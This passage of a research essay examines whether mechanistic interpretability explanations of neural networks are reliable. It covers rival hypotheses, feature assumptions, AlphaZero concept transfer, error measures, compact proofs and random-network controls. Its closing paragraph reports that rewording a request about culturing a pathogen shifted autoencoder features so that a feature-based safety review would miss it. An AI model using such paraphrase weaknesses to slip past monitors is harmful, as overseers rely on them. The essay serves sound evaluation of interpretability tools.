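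Like Stanford's cases, these can't be used to estimate how often accepted explanations fail, because the list includes only explanations that somebody replaced or revised. A team that merely confirmed an earlier account would also have had less to publish, which makes failures look more common than they are. But wrong explanations that nobody re-examined are missing from the record, which makes failures look rarer. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

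The cases are not independent either. The matrix account grew out of the clock account, so a mistake about how networks add angles could easily carry over to permutations. Researchers also borrowed ideas for better accounts from one task to use on another. Wu and colleagues, for example, guessed one of the key relations in the ρ-set circuit by analogy with a recent explanation of modular addition. It would be safer to count the whole history as one or two failures to think of an alternative than as five or six.

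These tasks could make the problem look larger than it is in other networks. The same function on a group can look like matrix entries, cosets or waves. A task with less mathematical structure might have fewer neat algorithms that could be mistaken for one another. The early teams also set themselves an unusually high standard by claiming complete explanations, which are easy to overturn. Nanda's team wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" their network, and Stander's team used the word "completely".

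But there are stronger reasons to think that the problem is worse elsewhere. Stander and colleagues list their advantages, including a small network, access to every possible input and a thoroughly studied task. They could run all 14,400 pairs of permutations in $S_5$ and compare each neuron with every subgroup. Mathematicians had long ago worked out the concepts the project needed. They still found the project difficult and the result surprising. Researchers who study how a language model answers a question about a film have no complete list of inputs, and they may not have the right concepts either.

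Claims about language models are often more modest than these, such as that a component copies a name from earlier in the text. Such a claim can hold even under a different algorithm, just as the key frequencies appear in both the clock and pizza algorithms. But it leaves more of the computation unexplained.

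## Which hypotheses do researchers tend to leave out?

Once somebody had thought of cosets, the coset algorithm was easy to state and to check, neuron by neuron. Other omissions are harder to repair. If a researcher has everything she needs to write down the right algorithm but has overlooked it, more time and patience would help. They would help much less if nobody could write the algorithm in the units she uses to describe the network, such as single directions or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). The same is true if the algorithm depends on a concept that no person has yet.

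### Algorithms that nobody wrote down

In the adding network, leaving out H3 was an oversight, because anyone who can write "add *a* and *b*, then add *c*" can also write "keep *a* and *b*, then add all three".

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible example from language models. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, which suggested editing those layers to change a fact. Later work found that locating a fact this way doesn't show where an edit will be effective. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had misidentified what those layers do because nobody had worked out, step by step, how the model produces its answer. A better explanation might involve the same layers and differ only in the role it gives them.

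This sort of gap is common because many studies find a component that affects the behaviour and stop there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, use research on songbirds to show how this can mislead. When experimenters suddenly silence a particular brain region in a zebra finch, its singing breaks down immediately, so the region seems to be necessary for song. But if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. A better explanation is that sudden silencing disrupts other circuits that receive signals from the region. Neuroscientists already had the vocabulary for this explanation, but the silencing experiment alone gave them no reason to consider it.

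### Is a feature always a single direction?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that most of the field works on the assumption that a network's basic parts are features. Researchers first looked for features in single neurons and only later in directions. Anyone who treated the neuron as the unit could test neurons carefully without ever considering a hypothesis about directions.

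The assumption that features are directions has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, networks represent many things as single directions. Researchers have a lot of evidence for this, having found many such directions and changed models' behaviour by adding or removing them. In the strong version, networks represent everything important this way, and each direction has a meaning that a person can state. A complete list of directions would then fully describe the computation. Few researchers defend the strong version explicitly, but anyone who plans to check a model by listing all its features relies on it.

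The strong version could easily be wrong. The networks that add modulo 113 place the numbers around circles, each of which takes up two dimensions. Neither dimension means anything alone, because the order of the numbers appears only in the two together. A sparse autoencoder could reproduce these activations with 113 entries, one for each number. That list would show that the network distinguishes the numbers, but not that it arranges them in a circle.

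A direction may also stand for something that makes sense only inside the computation, like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The inputs that activate it most strongly might have nothing obvious in common, so researchers couldn't label it in the usual way, by looking at what those inputs share. In other cases there may be no direction to find. A chess program may rank one move above another because thousands of simulated continuations went slightly better on average. The reasons for the ranking are then spread over the whole search, even though the program stores the result as one number.

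None of this proves that the strong version fails for a particular language model. But the success of sparse autoencoders is only weak evidence that it holds, because they return directions whatever the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out how much theory is built into the tool. It is built on the assumption that features are directions that are rarely active. Two popular designs, one that keeps only the strongest entries for each input and one that sets every entry below a threshold to zero, rely on the further assumption that a feature is rarely important when it is only weakly active. They would therefore miss a feature that decides the answer with a faint activation.

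Researchers can't solve this by dropping all assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that, in general, no method can separate data into its underlying factors without assuming something about their structure.

### Other units of description

Hu and colleagues propose that researchers treat the explanatory object as a hypothesis. The object could be a neuron, a direction, a circuit, population geometry or dynamics. Population geometry is the shape formed by the joint activity of many neurons, such as the circle in modular addition. Dynamics are the way activity moves from state to state over time. A dynamical explanation might be that a network's activity returns to the same state after a disturbance, which a list of features would not include.

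The single neuron is the obvious unit to study in brains and artificial networks, but it is only sometimes the right one. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read off what an animal's task required after excluding every neuron that individually responded to it, so a study of only those neurons would have missed that the others carried this information. In image networks, however, researchers have found single neurons that respond to recognizable objects and that change the network's output when manipulated.

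Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing an explanation at neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the rest of the population can also produce it. If a pattern across the population seems to explain it, they should check whether a few neurons are enough. This takes much less work than trying every possible unit, but it covers only the levels that people already know how to describe.

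They also cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same kind of data can find different individual features but largely the same subspaces, the larger spaces that groups of features occupy. This may mean that the subspace is the better unit. But a subspace is a coarser description, and coarser descriptions tend to be more stable. The same result could appear if the network had definite single directions and the autoencoders were bad at finding them.

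Vilas and colleagues found that researchers often choose a level of description only because earlier studies used it. They add that software for finding circuits doesn't remove the choice, because someone still has to specify what counts as a component.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists choose whether to study ecosystems, organs, cells or molecules according to their purpose, and they don't ask which level is the real one. If networks are similar, a description of population geometry and a circuit description could both be true. Some omissions would then be less serious, but an explanation in one unit can still leave out what someone needs to know. For example, a developer who deletes a direction to remove a behaviour needs to know whether other components will compensate.

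The right unit to study might also be larger than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of the model alone, but people mostly use systems that combine a model with tools, memory or other models. If a model writes a plan to a file and reads it back before each step, a researcher who looks only inside the model might find a feature for "consult the file" but not the plan.

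### Concepts that people do not have

Some explanations may need concepts that are missing from every current level of description. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. Interpretability research has mostly studied the overlap, the concepts that people and machines share. Kim is more interested in the concepts that only machines have. The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. Experts can partly explain it in hindsight, but according to Kim they still don't know how to generalize it.

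People may be able to understand a concept they have no word for. Kim compares explaining such a concept to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an attachment that grows slowly and lies somewhere between liking and loving. A foreigner can learn what it means, but only by learning a lot about Korean culture.

Kim also describes what can happen when researchers assume that the two circles are the same. For years, researchers explained image networks with saliency maps, which score the importance of each pixel. They used these maps partly because people can see pixels. In 2018, Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. The network's predictions became meaningless, but some of the maps looked almost the same. The maps had seemed informative because they used terms people understood, even though they revealed little about the network.

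Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" to mean machine concepts that affect the computation and that nobody could translate into human terms. These are only some of the concepts that the machine has and people lack. The others are concepts like *jeong*, which people could learn with effort and good explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts are important, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form says that people with enough time and aids such as external memory can understand everything important for the behaviour of the relevant kind of intelligence, and the weak form says they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind that can explain things at all can similarly understand any other mind of the same class.

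Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and they don't define the relevant class of intelligences. The comparison with computers gives it little support, since a person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still not understand how the model works. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds, which makes the conjecture important to the field but isn't evidence that it is true.

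Even if the conjecture is true, it does not solve the problem of unconceived alternatives. Darwin could probably have understood a common-cause theory of heredity if somebody had explained it to him. Explanatory optimism is about what people could eventually understand, but a test's reliability today depends on which explanations they have already thought of.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

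The best evidence about learning from machines comes from AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind. It learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and its search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. This is a reason for optimism, because a very different way of learning led to many of the same ideas. But the researchers began with a list of human concepts, so that part of the study could not show how many concepts outside the list the network had learned.

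Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the others. They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version might know something there that the weaker one did not. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with a worse line. They defined a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activations that uses few neurons and satisfies

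$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step *t*. Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation in the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation in the worse one. In other words, the concept is always at least as present in the preferred line. For a plan that works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

They then filtered the candidates with two tests. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct the concept's direction better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed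 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred play in the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

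| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply at least 0.3 if the sample is the 13 concepts, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

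In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke one of Black's pawns into advancing, which weakened Black's king, and then retreated the bishop to the same central square. AlphaZero later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade, and got a better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

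Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have helped rule out these explanations, but the researchers made that comparison only for the AI student. Still, grandmasters already spend their careers looking for moves that others miss, so encouragement to look harder probably explains only part of the improvement.

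The study is good evidence that people can use a machine to learn some ideas that they had not found in centuries of chess. It is weak evidence of how common such concepts are, because the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another version of AlphaZero. They also searched only for single directions, and they note that they could have missed concepts that the network represents non-linearly. Their method can therefore find a concept that nobody has named, but only if it fits their initial assumption about features.

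No one fully put the concepts into words either. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the queen sacrifice puzzles have in common. A grandmaster may be able to use an idea without anyone being able to state it, but an interpretability researcher has to state a hypothesis before deriving predictions from it.

Chess is also an unusually easy place to do this because, as Kim points out, everyone knows who the best players are and which side won. In medicine, good doctors disagree, so it would be much harder to tell a new insight from a mistake.

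### Networks compared with nature

In some ways, neural networks are much easier to study than natural systems. Researchers have full access to the weights and activations and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, can repeat an experiment exactly. They can also alter one copy of a network and keep another unchanged. Nobody in Darwin's time could remove the gemmules from one of two identical animals to see what happened to its offspring.

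These advantages mostly help researchers test hypotheses rather than think of them. A physicist who could see every particle in the atmosphere would still need the concept of a storm. Researchers can see a network's activations, but they can't directly see the features in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could look for them. Stanford's argument is strongest for things that are hard to observe, as a network's algorithm is.

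Brain research suggests that complete access to a network may not be enough to explain it. Some neuroscientists hoped that a detailed map of the brain's connections would reveal how it produces thought. Vilas and colleagues quote the judgement that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason was that brain circuits rarely correspond one to one with the steps of a mental process. Researchers had long known which circuits take part in speech, but they understood those circuits better once they had proposed what steps speech requires.

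Some features of neural networks make rival explanations harder to find. Nobody designed the algorithm in a trained network, so researchers can't assume that it has parts with distinct purposes, as an engineer can when taking apart a rival company's engine. The largest networks are far too big to examine completely. They are also recent, and developers often replace a model before many people have studied it, so the search for rival explanations is often short.

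Even so, full access to a network makes it easier to correct a mistake once somebody has a new idea. Researchers reanalysed the published clock and pizza networks more than two years later, whereas nobody can rerun a nineteenth-century breeding experiment on the same animals.

### Ways to widen the set of hypotheses

The simplest remedy is for researchers to ask, before running an experiment, what else could produce the result they expect, and to write down those rival explanations. Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. Predicting what should stay unchanged is useful because many explanations imply that damaging a component will have some effect.

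Researchers can also find rival hypotheses by studying a network's mistakes. Williams and colleagues suggest looking at unusual inputs and patterns of failure, because different algorithms tend to fail on different inputs. The pizza algorithm, for example, has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. A researcher who noticed weak scores for those pairs would have had a reason to doubt the clock algorithm before anyone had described the pizza algorithm.

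A researcher who has several rival hypotheses can choose an intervention for which they predict different results. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Both sides of a brain region called the anterior lateral motor cortex were active during the delay. Each side might maintain the plan on its own, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other.

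When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the delay ended. They concluded that either side can maintain the plan, and that an undisturbed side can restore the other. This explanation combines elements of redundancy and mutual dependence. An experiment designed to choose between known hypotheses can therefore lead researchers to a combination that was not on their original list.

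Independent teams help if they bring different assumptions. Stanford cites models by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who share information more freely reach agreement sooner but are more likely to settle on a wrong or inferior view. Ten teams that all use sparse autoencoders might check one another's work very well and still miss the same non-linear feature. It would be better for some of them to start with different units or tools, and to compare results only after each has proposed an explanation. (How much their findings overlap also provides a way to estimate what all of them missed.)

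Software can propose hypotheses faster than people can. Méloux and colleagues had a program list every explanation of a small network that a fixed language could express, including many that nobody would have bothered to write down. For larger networks, a language-model agent could propose dozens of rival explanations before testing any, instead of moving on after its first success. This would help most with algorithms that people have merely overlooked. An agent that learned about interpretability from published papers may well favor the units of description used in those papers, so researchers would have to ask it explicitly for others.

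### Do funding and peer review narrow the search?

Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that scientists have become worse at finding radical alternatives, even though there are now more scientists. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, many researchers were amateurs with their own money and could pursue ideas that their colleagues thought foolish. Professional scientists' jobs depend on their colleagues' opinions. Since the Second World War, most academic scientists have also had to persuade a panel of colleagues to fund a project before they can begin it. In large research groups, junior scientists mostly work on a senior scientist's ideas.

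Stanford notes that researchers under 40 won over half of the competitive research awards from the US National Institutes of Health in 1980, but fewer than 17% in 2003. Stanford also cites a study from 2000 in which reviewers rated invented papers that supported conventional treatments above invented papers that supported unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence. Raynard Kington, then acting director of the National Institutes of Health, said the grant system probably discourages research that could transform a field. Richard Klausner, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, said everyone he had talked to about the system agreed it was not working.

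This is a good case that grant panels are cautious, but much weaker evidence that science as a whole finds fewer alternatives, because nobody knows how many good ideas the panels have prevented. Stanford concedes that it is hard to weigh these effects against the benefits of a larger and more diverse community. Much of his evidence comes from American biomedical research, where experiments are expensive. Re-examining a small neural network costs very little, so a sceptic can usually do it without a panel's approval.

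Conservatism comes from more than grant panels. Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, proposes that some of it is inherent in research itself. Sparse autoencoders are a plausible example in interpretability. When they began to find features that people could recognize, a large share of the field's researchers started working on them. This was a sensible response to a promising result, but it left fewer people to look for explanations that the tool can't express.

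Stanford has also argued that scientific realists have little reason to encourage a search for radical alternatives, because they think such alternatives are unlikely to be true. Dellsén examines this argument in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*. Realists still have a reason to encourage the search, since a thorough search that found no rival would support their position.

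## Can researchers measure what an explanation leaves unexplained?

Searching for rival explanations takes time and has no obvious stopping point. Researchers can get quicker feedback by measuring how much of the network their current explanation fails to account for. For example, the matrix account of the permutation networks left 12% of the variance unmatched, but researchers could not tell from the size of that figure how much of the account would have to change.

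### Behaviour recovered

For a circuit in a small network, the circuit error (how often the circuit disagrees with the full network) measures the remainder. In language models, researchers more often compare losses. (A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word.) Let $L_M$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_0$ the loss after deleting the part under study, and $L_E$ the loss when the explanation's version of that part takes its place. The loss recovered is

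$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{L_E - L_M}{L_0 - L_M}.$$

A value of 1 means the replacement did not hurt performance, and 0 means it was no better than deletion. The score depends heavily on what counts as deletion. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and the explanation's version has a loss of 3. If deletion raises the loss to 10, the explanation scores 0.875. If a gentler deletion raises it only to 4, the same explanation scores 0.5. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call for standardized evaluation and propose a framework with five dimensions.

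Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces activations with ones from other real inputs, as an interchange intervention does, rather than deleting them. The hypothesis determines which inputs are interchangeable at each site. In the adding network, H1 (the hypothesis that a site holds *a* + *b*) implies that inputs are interchangeable at that site if their first two numbers have the same sum. On the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can therefore replace the site's activation with the one from (3, 0, 8), and the network should still output 6. Any component that is irrelevant under H1 gets its activation from a random input. The loss recovered after all these replacements shows how much of the behaviour the hypothesis preserves.

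This test is stricter than swapping one site, because it also tests the claim that the other components don't matter. But a network that follows H3, and so stores *a* and *b* separately, also passes. Its later layer adds 3, 0 and 3 to output 6. The measured remainder for H1 would therefore be zero, even though the network doesn't follow H1.

### The error of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a network's activations exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. To see whether this error matters, researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million entries, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

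*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports the loss recovered by a crosscoder on a 33-million-parameter model that wrote simple stories. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to reconstruct many layers at once. The loss recovered fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. An average over the layers would have hidden how little the crosscoder captured near the output. It had only 1,536 features, so a larger one would probably do better.

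*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives evidence that the error has structure. If it were random noise, there would be nothing in it to explain. A linear formula can predict much of the error from the activations. The researchers separated this linear part from the remaining, nonlinear part and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and found less interpretable features. They suggest that, compared with the linear part, the nonlinear part may contain fewer features that the original autoencoder had not learned yet.

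A larger autoencoder might therefore explain some of the linear part. The nonlinear part is more worrying, because it could include structure that a sum of directions can't express. It could also be a distortion that the autoencoder introduces, in which case researchers could learn little about the network from it.

Enlarging the autoencoder reduces the error, but a small error does not always mean that researchers understand the network. For example, an autoencoder with a separate entry for every input would reconstruct them all without explaining anything about the network.

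### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. To draw one, researchers replace some of the model's blocks of neurons with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input. At each layer and word position, the researchers add an error node, which supplies the difference between the block's actual output and the transcoder's prediction.

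With these corrections, the new model behaves exactly like the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only on the given input, because the corrections are specific to it. The match is no evidence that the features are useful, since the error nodes would produce it even if the features were useless. To judge the features, researchers can instead measure how much of the influence passes through the error nodes.

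*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on two such scores, averaged over 100 prompts. The completeness score measures, for each node separately, the share of incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score measures whole paths from the input words to the answer, and is the share of influence that never passes through an error node. The best design scored 0.902 for completeness but only 0.617 for replacement.

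The gap is expected when a path has several steps. If error nodes supplied a tenth of the influence at every step, only $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ of it would avoid them over five steps. A graph can therefore be nine-tenths explained at each node while about 41% of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

An explanation can get a perfect replacement score without simplifying the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the model's own neurons as the features. With all the neurons included, the score is 1.0 because there is nothing left to correct, but the graph just reproduces the network. So the score is informative only alongside the number of active features. With 10 to 100 active features, one published family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another common type did not.

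### Guarantees instead of averages

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more demanding test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. Trying every input establishes a small network's accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A compact proof needs less computation because it uses the explanation to skip most of the cases. Researchers can then judge the explanation by how much accuracy the proof guarantees and how much computation the proof requires.

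Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the networks copy the number that gets the most attention. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to assume the values that would hurt accuracy most, which they call a pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing instead fills the same gaps with typical values.

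| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Treat the network's pathways separately | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also use the explanation of what the pathways do | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without one technique for bounding sums | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than trying every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs that need less computation rely on more of the explanation, and the guarantee drops wherever the real network differs from it.

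### The verifier for permutation networks

Wu and colleagues applied the method to their networks that combine permutations of five items. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and returns a guaranteed accuracy. It has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of permutations, find a lower bound on the idealized network's margin, which is how far its score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one.
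3. Find an upper bound on the distance between the two networks, which is how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance.

To see why this works, let $\tilde f$ be the idealized network's score, $f$ the real network's score, $c$ the right answer and $z$ any wrong one. Then

$$f(c) - f(z) = \big[\tilde f(c) - \tilde f(z)\big] - \big[\tilde f(c) - f(c) + f(z) - \tilde f(z)\big].$$

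The first bracket is at least the margin, and the second is at most the distance. If the margin is larger than the distance, the real network must score $c$ above every wrong answer. Suppose the idealized network gives the right answer 10 points and the best wrong answer 6, a margin of 4. If each of the real network's scores is within 1 point of the idealized one, the distance is at most 2 and the right answer still scores highest. If each score could be off by 3 points, the distance could be 6, more than the margin, so the verifier can't count that pair even if the network gets it right.

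A false explanation can't inflate the result. It produces an idealized network that is far from the real one, and the guarantee falls.

The explanation saves computation because an idealized network that follows the ρ-set account has the same margin for every pair, so the verifier runs it once instead of 14,400 times. The verifier then bounds the distance between the real and idealized networks directly from the weights. For the coset account, it builds the idealized network by averaging each neuron's weights within the cosets.

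| Method | Networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | All 100 | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | All 100 | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account | All 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set account | The 55 with no detected deviation from the account | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The verifier guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others, so the 50.4% average does not describe a typical network. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the 45 networks that deviated from the account contributed almost nothing to that average.

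Those 45 networks were as accurate as the rest, so the failed guarantees singled them out when no test of their answers would have. The networks whose neurons lacked a common direction had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs of vectors use an approximation similar to one that other researchers found in modular addition, but they have not shown this.

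### What a poor guarantee means

The coset account got 0%, although the regularities it describes are present in all 100 networks. The account is incomplete rather than wrong, and the verifier has to use the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified. The idealized coset networks had positive margins, but the upper bound on the distance was much larger than those margins.

Researchers also have to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and they may do it badly. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been stronger than necessary. For the number-picking networks, one mathematical technique doubled the guarantee without any new insight into the network (see the last two rows of the table).

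Wu and colleagues therefore regard a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one as only weak evidence against it. On these networks, causal interventions were better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### Compact proofs for larger networks

Nobody has yet produced a useful guarantee of this kind for a whole language model. The main obstacle is that errors compound. If layer $l$ can stretch an incoming error by a factor $K_l$ and adds a new error of up to $\delta_l$, the total error after that layer satisfies

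$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l .$$

If each layer can double the error it receives and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error each layer adds. In a real network many of these errors would partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this unless the explanation covers the errors.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how a program could build a proof from any crosscoder, instead of a person writing one by hand for each model. The resulting bounds are vacuous for a whole model, though not for a single block of neurons, partly because the proof treats features separately, while several features usually act on the same neuron in the real network. On average, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. The researchers raised this to 60% by penalizing such overlaps in training, while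 making reconstruction almost no worse, so better explanations might tighten the bounds considerably.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, obtained exact results at the scale of GPT-2 by removing a normalization step from the network, replacing attention heads with short programs and recalibrating their outputs. An automated solver then checked the result on a specified set of inputs. For a task with quotation marks, a circuit of three connections passed. For almost the same task with brackets, an extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads. These guarantees apply only to the altered network.

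Very small networks can also be hard to explain fully. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC judges its understanding of a network by "surprise accounting", which adds up, in bits, the surprise in the facts that a researcher had to check in the weights and any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains afterward. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

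One of the networks has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC's explanation required checking the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), four comparisons (4 bits) and two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in $2^{11}$ (22 bits). Training plausibly had to select for all 40 of these bits, so ARC considers this network understood. ARC more or less understands another network with 32 parameters.

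Researchers could not fully explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons compute, and they built a 22-neuron network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the ones they had designed, so knowing a good algorithm for the task did not tell them which algorithm the network used.

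ARC now mostly looks for estimates rather than proofs, which avoids assuming the worst at every step. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that calculates a network's average output from its weights more accurately than running sample inputs does with the same amount of computation. So far the method works on wide networks with random weights. ARC says that matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

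### Controls on randomized networks

A method can also leave little unexplained because it would find an "explanation" in anything. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately did not correct for making many comparisons, the standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

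The equivalent control in interpretability is a network of the same design with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on randomized versions of Pythia models. In many settings, the reconstruction error and interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on trained models, autoencoders with some parts left at random values found features that scored nearly as well for interpretability as those from fully trained autoencoders.

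*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to *B* randomized ones, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

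In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The word embeddings that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variance. With random layers on top, this dropped to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better. The trained layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

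The information may still be present despite these failures. Random layers preserve much of what is in the text, so a probe or an autoencoder can find real properties of the input that the network did not compute. As a control, randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomizing one block tests what that block contributes.

### Which inputs does the result cover?

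Most of these measures are averages over some set of inputs, and an explanation can do much worse on others.

| Measure | What the result depends on |
|---|---|
| Circuit error, loss recovered, causal scrubbing | The test inputs, and what replaces the removed activations |
| Reconstruction error | The test inputs, and the text used to train the autoencoder |
| Replacement and completeness scores | The prompts, with a separate graph for each |
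| Compact proof | The declared set of inputs, all of which it covers |
| Randomized control | The test inputs, and the kind of randomization |

Makelov and colleagues found in 2024 that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions lowered the model's performance by 10% if the autoencoder had been trained on text for the task, and by 40% if it had been trained on general text.

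In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how much explanations change when a sentence is reworded. They replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, the two lists shared about 11 features on average, and about 5 after a full paraphrase. In one example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activated features for pathogens. After a small change of wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so a safety reviewer who relied on them would have let the request through.

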